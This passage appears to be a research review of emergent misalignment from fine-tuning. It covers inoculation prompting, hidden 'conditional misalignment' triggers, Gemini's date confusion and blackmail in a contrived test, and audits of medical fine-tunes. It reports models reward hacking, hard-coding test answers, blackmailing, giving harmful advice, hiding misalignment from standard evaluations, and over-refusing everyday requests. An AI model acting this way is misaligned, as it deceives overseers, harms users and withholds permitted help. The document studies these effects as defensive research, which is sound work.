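| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Persona steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |

Kaczér and colleagues use the narrow score to check whether a defence interferes with the customer's task, even though no provider wants to preserve bad legal advice. The KL penalty and persona steering nearly eliminated the broad misalignment but also blocked much of what the data taught. Interleaving removed most of the broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour almost intact.

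The selected examples come from a comparison of models. Kaczér and colleagues computed each example's average loss per token under an aligned model, $L_{\text{aligned}}$, and under several deliberately misaligned ones, $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$. They then ranked the examples by

$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5. High scorers are answers that an aligned model would readily give and a misaligned one would not, so training on them should pull against the misaligned character. None of the misaligned models had trained on the customer's subject, which makes the test realistic for a provider facing new data.

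Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals. Kaczér and colleagues noticed more incoherent answers to general questions with these included, so they filtered them out by keyword. With the refusals left in, the 32-billion-parameter model had a broad misalignment rate of 11.3%, more than twice its rate with random examples.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that interleaving selected examples is the best defence overall. The smaller model's results support this. In the larger model, selection beat random choice by only 0.7 points with 5% extra data, and each figure comes from a single run. With 50% extra data the advantage was large, but this required ten times as much added text. The rates are also specific to this study, since Domingues and colleagues stress that such figures shift with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of the scoring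 with a stronger judge, the ranking of the defences stayed the same, but the absolute scores could change.

### Tasks that the KL penalty blocked

A defence can also hinder fine-tuning for customers whose data is harmless, so Kaczér and colleagues built a task that requires a model to override what it learned in earlier training. The model has to simplify algebraic expressions, but on the harder levels the four arithmetic signs swap meanings. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

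| Training | Normal signs | Altered, level 1 | Altered, level 2 | Altered, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT with selected examples | 37.1 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 38.5 |

The model learned none of the altered levels with the KL penalty, while every other defence left learning roughly unharmed. The penalty compares the fine-tuned model with the original on the prompts where the customer wants a new answer, so some conflict with learning that answer is unavoidable.

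Still, it is surprising that a weight of 0.1 stopped the learning completely. Suppose the original model is certain of the old answer, and the new model gives the new answer a probability $p$. With the divergence measured from the original model to the new one, the combined loss is

$$-\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/1.1$, or about 91%. On this simple account the new answer should still win easily. The failure may therefore depend on details such as how the code adds up the penalty over tokens, and a smaller weight might have worked.

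The KL penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic task. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It scored 41.6% after ordinary SFT, 44.6% with the KL penalty and 48.8% with persona steering.

Persona steering failed in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% on school mathematics with ordinary reinforcement learning, but fell to 38.3% when the researchers added the evil vector at the strength used for SFT. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find good answers by sampling, and the vector probably made its samples worse. Inoculation prompting and interleaving did not impair the model's learning.

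Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, raise a more general objection to KL penalties. If a test only measures whether a narrow habit stays narrow, any method that limits generalisation will score well, but developers usually want some of what a model learns to carry over to new prompts. They therefore built nine tests in which the model learns a wanted and an unwanted trait from the same data, and both would normally spread. In one, they translated dangerous advice about extreme sports into French, and the model should learn to speak French everywhere without becoming misaligned. A KL penalty on neutral text did worst overall among the established methods, even when they picked the best of three weights for each test.

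### Inoculation prompting

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. In a toy example, Daniel Tan's group rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in capitalised Spanish, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Normally the model picks up both habits. When every training prompt began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English, often still in capitals.

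Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. The SFT loss shows how this could work. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on that word falls from 4.6 to 0.1, and the gradient with respect to its log-odds falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Training then pushes the model towards Spanish about a tenth as hard, but still pushes it towards capitals.

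They tested this explanation by first teaching a Qwen model that a character named Alice answers in capitals and one named Bob answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented facts worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. The meaning of the prompt therefore matters, not just the presence of extra text.

The same approach worked against emergent misalignment. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated it in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) or eccentric tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A placebo prompt that described writing code but didn't mention the flaws did not reduce the misalignment.

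In the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, Nevan Wichers's group trained a Qwen base model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. The examples had presumably taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions without teaching it to cheat.

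Wichers and colleagues also found that prompts can be chosen by how strongly they elicit the bad behaviour before training. Prompts that elicit it more strongly tend to protect against it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth test, with the Qwen base model, some prompts protected against cheating even though none elicited it, so elicitation can't fully explain the protection. Wording can also matter, as in a sycophancy test where changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

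Model size and training settings also matter. Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation cut broad misalignment by 85% in the larger Qwen model but only 39% in the smaller one. The smaller model may have been less convincing in the role of the evil assistant, but they did not test this.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that an inoculation prompt protected Qwen3-8B from misalignment at a low learning rate but not at a high one. They trained the model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. At a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, it gave misaligned answers to 54.0% of general questions without inoculation and 11.3% with it. At $8\times10^{-4}$, models trained with and without inoculation did about equally badly, so aggressive training can make this defence ineffective as well as cause the misalignment it is meant to prevent.

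An inoculation prompt also does little against behaviour that the model can't or won't produce on request. Riché and colleagues propose replacing the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They train one adapter on the bad behaviour alone, freeze it, attach it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first. In three tests with behaviour that prompts could not elicit, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher, the adapters suppressed the behaviour well, and inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. Averaged over all nine tests, the adapters best balanced suppressing the bad trait with keeping the good one, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

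### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Mixed data and inoculation might hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues found that their GPT-4.1 models misbehaved only when a prompt mentioned teaching. They then found similar results with three common remedies, and they call this pattern conditional misalignment.

Their simplest test used recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a set with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and lost no accuracy on a test of truthfulness. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the question came from a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

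They then mixed insecure code with ordinary chat, with the chat answers generated by GPT-4.1. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%. A developer who saw these results would probably have concluded that the problem was solved. Next they added a system prompt with an instruction to write every answer as a Python string. This prompt resembles the training data but contains no harmful request.

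| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3 | 31.2 |
| 90% | 25.0 | 43.3 |

Cutting the share of bad data from 90% to 20% hardly reduced GPT-4o's misbehaviour, which included harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

Training on good data afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chats. Under the Python prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. That is about 10 answers in 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions. They count this as a failure, which is strictly correct because the original model gave no misaligned answers, but the evidence that later training hides misalignment is far weaker than the evidence that mixing does.

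Inoculation left the least predictable triggers. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt and trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time, depending on the system prompt, even with prompts as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same system prompts didn't have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

For the dataset built from Hitler's biography, the researchers used the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which suppressed the persona in nine of ten models when they had no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, those nine gave their name as Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% for models never inoculated. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some models, even though it gives the opposite instruction. A different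 inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, all worded much like the prompt itself, so the size of this problem varies a lot between prompts.

Anthropic has reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers and reason before replying. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two conditions separately in SFT. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B trivia questions, with a prompt to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. To keep the data from just repeating the models' usual output, they discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a".

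When the inoculation prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the standard questions after training on its own lies, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on its own lies (on-policy data) also removed the misalignment under prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt. On-policy data had the same benefit for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B.

Training on answers that included reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.1 more. Its rate under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after training on another model's plain answers, and 3.1% after training on answers with the reasoning included. The reasoning often includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which may explain the lie away more fully than the prompt does. However, the rate fell to 6.3% even when the researchers deleted the reasoning before training, so much of the improvement came from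 something else about those answers.

These results matter for interleaving. In the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, the models still gave bad legal or medical answers at nearly the full rate after their general answers had improved. This was intended, but it means the models had learned to misbehave in some contexts and not others. The comparison did not test whether a general question that touched on medicine would bring out the broader misalignment. A provider who doesn't know what is wrong with a customer's data would also struggle to guess which prompts to try.

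### Why clean data can strengthen a bad association

In the mixing experiments, the bad data would have caused misbehaviour on its own, and adding good data confined it. Clarke and colleagues found cases where bad data had almost no effect until they added good data. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of gaming a grading criterion, each with an inoculation prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. Under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training.

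They then kept the total at 970 but replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under a normal assistant prompt. Despite there being fewer bad examples, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt, while it stayed at 4.5% under the normal prompt.

They explain this with a regression model that has two weights. The weight $b_{\text{task}}$ measures how much of the bad trait the model attributes to the kind of task, and $b_{\text{trig}}$ measures how much it attributes to the trigger, which here is the inoculation prompt. Every bad example contains both, so the data only constrain $b_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{trig}}$ to be close to 1, and any split between the two weights fits equally well.

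A penalty on large changes decides the split. Clarke and colleagues assume that the task is the stronger signal inside the network, because it shapes the whole request and answer. Attributing the trait to the task then takes a smaller change. With $n_p$ bad examples and $n_c$ clean ones, training minimises

$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

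Here $a$ and $c$ are the costs of using the task and the trigger, with $a$ much smaller than $c$, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on the same task. Each clean example shows the task without the trait, so it makes blaming the task more expensive. The solution is

$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 bad examples and no clean data, the weight on the task, $b_{\text{task}}$, is 0.96 and the weight on the trigger, $b_{\text{trig}}$, is 0.03. The model's replies will therefore look normal in an ordinary conversation that includes the trigger but not the task. Adding 10,000 clean examples of the same task ($q = 1$) lowers the task's weight to 0.10 and raises the trigger's to 0.69, although the bad examples are unchanged. If the clean data are unrelated to the task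 ($q = 0$), the trigger's weight stays at 0.03.

The experiments broadly follow this pattern. Clarke and colleagues replaced the matching clean answers with unrelated data, and the rate under the inoculation prompt was 9.7% with general instructions from Alpaca and 6.0% with school mathematics, no higher than with bad data alone.

In a harmless version of the experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German, but after the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. In one such model, the name moved the internal activations strongly towards those that a request for German produces. A model trained only on Michael's lists moved slightly in that direction,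 with or without the name, as expected if it had attributed answering in German to the list task.

These results come from two small language models and an even smaller image classifier, trained on data that the researchers constructed. The regression also wrongly predicts that bad data alone will never create a strong trigger, since 50,000 German number lists did so in the smaller language model. The effect did not appear with risky financial advice, which caused misalignment even without clean data. Adding 30,000 general instructions to that advice lowered the misalignment rate on prompts without the trigger from about 22% to 5%.

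A provider that tests a suspicious batch of data in isolation may get a falsely reassuring result. Clarke and colleagues suggest that, before mixing data, providers remove features that mark where it came from, such as a template used by only one source, but they have not tested this.

### Rewarding good behaviour in reinforcement learning

If bad behaviour on one subject can spread to others, good behaviour might spread too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), tested this with reinforcement learning rather than SFT. The researchers wrote artificial conversations that tested 15 traits under pressure, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. In one, a user might want help with a risky firmware update. The model wrote its own replies, and a grader rewarded those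 that showed the trait being tested.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. The researchers compared the two models on 53 tests they had not trained for, covering deception, reward hacking, safety, health and other areas. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of the tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

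The gains extended to subjects the training conversations didn't cover, so overlap with the tests doesn't explain them. When the 5% contained only health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Results on health tests also improved when the conversations excluded health and science.

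The reward was essential. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. So adding such conversations to a training mixture may do little unless something in the training also favours the good replies. SFT on well-chosen replies might do this, but the study did not test it.

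The model also refused more prompts in the alignment tests (23.9%, up from 13.2% for the baseline) and more everyday requests (2.7%, up from 1.5%). Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model still scored higher than the baseline on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only prompts that both models had answered. It lost no measured ability in science, mathematics or programming.

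Finally, they fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a model that had received no reinforcement learning.

| Test | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

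The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less. Jagadeesh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the comparison can't separate the effect of the trait conversations from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. To test resistance to harmful prompts, they used a fairer baseline that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning. When the models were prompted to give bad medical guidance, the average score on five health tests fell by 0.25 for this baseline and 0.12 for the trait-trained model.

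## Observations of production models

The surest way to test whether fine-tuning data have harmed a commercial model would be to retrain it on different data and compare the results, which only its developer can do. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published two informal reports on experiments of roughly this kind with its Gemini models. Other evidence comes from a developer that published its replay recipe and from audits of fine-tuned models that anyone can download.

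### How much of Gemini's behaviour comes from SFT

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with copies trained only through pretraining and SFT, without later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered decisions in ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and cheating when asked to make a program run faster. The researchers also gave the models 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's service for trying out its models, and had a judge model look for unwanted behaviour in the responses.

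The SFT-only copies behaved much like the production models, which surprised the researchers. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, and they warn against assuming the same of other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. One reader suggested a less general explanation, that Gemini's reinforcement learning may do little for safety. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because both kinds of model had been through both stages. Separating them would require changing the SFT data.

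### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

If a model picks up a bad trait in SFT, the obvious remedy is to find the examples that show the trait and delete them. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* investigates why this often works badly. It covers three traits of the SFT-only Gemini:

- Negative emotion, which a judge scored from 0 to 10 while the researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong.
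- Date confusion, the share of answers in which the model doubted that the year was really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. The test had 800 prompts.
- Blackmail, the share of runs in which the model blackmailed someone in a scenario that the researchers themselves call highly contrived.

They compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, whose SFT data are public and which showed none of these traits. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the source of the answers. One set was the answers used to train Olmo, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Another came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 produced one set each.

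Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers but not when the model trained on Olmo's answers. The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion they selected the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 where either answer involved role-play. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on four versions of each dataset:

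| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |

Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts (5% to 7% of the total) removed the trait, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect. This may be because, after deletion, the SFT loss no longer directly trains the model's behaviour on dates, so that behaviour depends on what the model generalises from more than 9,000 other Gemini answers. Replacement keeps the date prompts and trains the model on different answers to them.

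The result is clearer for date confusion than for blackmail. None of the other selections the researchers tried affected date confusion more than they expected, but almost all affected blackmail. Blackmail increased when they added Gemini's answers to just 89 safety-dataset prompts that one of the models had refused. DeepMind thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role. That may be right, but the role-play result is weak evidence for it if so many different subsets can bring out the behaviour.

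### Why filtering fails

Google DeepMind considers seven explanations, and the experiments count against most of them for date confusion and blackmail. Both traits appeared or disappeared when only the SFT answers changed, so pretraining had not fixed them. Because the prompts stayed the same in those runs, the results also count against two explanations based on the prompts. One is that the prompts don't establish how the model should behave in the test, so it falls back on habits from pretraining. The other is that certain prompts distort the model's behaviour whatever the answers.

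Subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through unrelated data, is also unlikely. It depends on the teacher and student having started from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The three traits also responded differently to the data, which contradicts the simplest form of another explanation, that pretraining has already taught the model a complete Gemini character and SFT merely gets the model to adopt it.

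Two explanations remain. The filtered answers may still contain mild versions of the trait, or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is and take on the rest of that assistant's behaviour. The second explanation resembles Betley's account of insecure code. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which they treat as mild evidence for the second explanation. However, the combined effect of many mild examples could produce the same curve, so it is still unclear which explanation is correct.

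Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the model trained on Olmo's prompts, and the source of the answers made little difference. The researchers did not investigate the cause, which could be something missing from Gemini's own prompts or frustrating exchanges found only in them. Pretraining also seems to matter, since Olmo showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini after training on the same data.

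A list of the topics a dataset covers is therefore not enough for a developer trying to make it representative. Datasets with identical prompts produced different behaviour, and a model trained on one with no date prompts still learned to doubt the date. For two of the three traits, the source of the answers mattered more than the topics. Replacing answers is more promising than deletion, but it requires a teacher without the trait, and the new teacher may pass on its own faults. Models trained on answers from Kimi and GLM also moved towards their teachers' scores.

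These experiments come closer to a production model than most, but they used models retrained on only 10,000 SFT prompts, not the product itself. Olmo is also an awkward comparison for blackmail because it almost never noticed the opportunity. However, Gemini trained on Olmo's answers noticed it only slightly less often than the other versions and was the least likely to blackmail when it did, so lack of ability can't explain the whole drop in blackmail. Date confusion may not be unique to Google's models. A reader of Google DeepMind's report ran a quick test in which two of Google's open Gemma models doubted the date not much more than a Qwen model did.

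### Replay in a released model

A model's tendency to pick up its teacher's habits helps it keep its skills when the teacher is the original model. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a released model whose training relied on this. Locai Labs fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, to carry out command-line tasks, speak Welsh and understand British customs. Nvidia had published Nemotron's post-training data, so Drayson could replay some of the original examples as well as generate new ones.

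The mixture had about 116,000 examples, including three replay components:

- 8,200 answers that the unmodified Nemotron gave to chat and instruction prompts, some with its reasoning and some without.
- 2,060 longer reasoning traces, also from Nemotron.
- 15,000 instruction-following conversations from Nemotron's original post-training data.

Drayson puts on-policy data at 22% of the examples. This matches the combined share of these three components, although the largest consists of old training data, not new samples from the model. The share is much smaller than the 83% general data in Ding and Wang's mixture. By token count it is only about 10%, because the command-line recordings average nearly 20,000 tokens each. The share used in training may have been higher, since training ran on sequences of 2,048 tokens and may have cut the recordings short.

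The table gives scores in per cent, with Nemotron's optional reasoning switched on or off.

| Test | Reasoning | Nemotron | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | On | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Welsh science questions | Off | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Welsh general knowledge | Off | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| Instructions with several conditions (IFBench) | Off | 37.4 | 41.8 |
| Instructions with several conditions (IFBench) | On | 69.7 | 73.8 |
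| Precise instructions (IFEval) | Off | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | On | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | On | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Malicious tasks completed, lower is better | Off | 78.6 | 73.4 |
| Malicious tasks completed, lower is better | On | 55.4 | 53.8 |

Nemotron learned its new tasks and no score got worse. Some of the gains come from small tests. It answered nine more of the 50 questions on the Welsh science test and completed five more of the 55 tasks on the command-line test. The safety result is only partly reassuring, because Nemotron already completed more than half of the 110 malicious tasks, so its refusal rate had less room to fall than that of a model that refused nearly all of them.

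Drayson credits replay with preventing forgetting, but did not train a 120-billion-parameter version without replay. The training was also gentle, with one epoch of LoRA at a peak learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, and this alone might have preserved most of the model's earlier skills.

A pilot on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron included runs with and without synthetic replay. The IFEval score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 without replay and to 88.2 with it. Replay did not help mathematics, where the score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without it and to 81.1 with it. The comparison is not clean, because Drayson also adjusted the learning rate and other settings between runs. In a second set of runs, with reasoning off, adding Welsh conversations to the replay mixture lowered the IFEval score to 76.9, compared with 83.7 for the original model. Drayson responded by adding the original instruction data to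 the final mixture.

### Audits of released fine-tunes

Most people who download a specialised model can't inspect its training recipe, but they can test the model. The most informative audit of released medical models is *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, seven of them medical, on 1,100 dangerous medical questions about subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. GPT-5 judged the answers, and human experts reviewed a sample to check the scoring. The table compares four of the medical models with the general assistant from the same family.

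| Model | Unsafe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8 |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 22.6 |

The other three medical models gave unsafe answers to 11.0%, 61.8% and 62.7% of the questions. UltraMedical gave concrete harmful guidance in 47.5% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the general Llama.

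Li and colleagues present UltraMedical as their clearest example of fine-tuning making a model less safe. This holds only if UltraMedical started from the Instruct version of Llama, because a medical model built on the base model would have had no safety training from Meta to lose. Only one of the three medical Llamas in the table has "Instruct" in its name, and its rate rose by just 3.2 points.

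In a second audit, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave models controlling a simulated hospital robot 270 harmful commands, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. They paired 14 medical models with general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The test may be a poor measure of lost safety, though, because the median violation rate across the open-weight models was 72.8%, and many of the general models probably had little safety to lose. Refusing to push a patient out of bed also requires a different judgement from withholding a toxic dose.

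*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, and found large changes in safety. The same model often improved on some tests and got worse on others. A hospital or law firm therefore can't rely on tests of the original model, or on a single test of the fine-tuned one.

There is less evidence on financial models. Cisco's *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* tested three released variants of Llama-2-7B, for biomedicine, finance and law, and reported that fine-tuning made harmful responses more than 22 times as likely. But the original Llama-2 chat model gave so few harmful answers in other studies that even a small absolute increase could produce a ratio that large.

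The average damage also depends on which models an auditor picks. *Safety Direction Adapter* reports a mean safety loss of 4.9 points for eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and no mean loss for the Qwen models. One of the eight is the base model, which is not a fine-tune of the Instruct version. Without it, the mean loss is 3.1 points, and the other seven range from a loss of 14.2 to a gain of 6.2. The researchers chose the models by hand from those with good documentation and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so these averages don't describe a typical downloaded model.

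None of these audits assigned training data at random. The people who released the models chose the starting model, the data and the learning rate together, and often disclosed only some of those choices. If a medical model gives dangerous answers, the cause may be narrow data, aggressive training or a starting model that was already unsafe.
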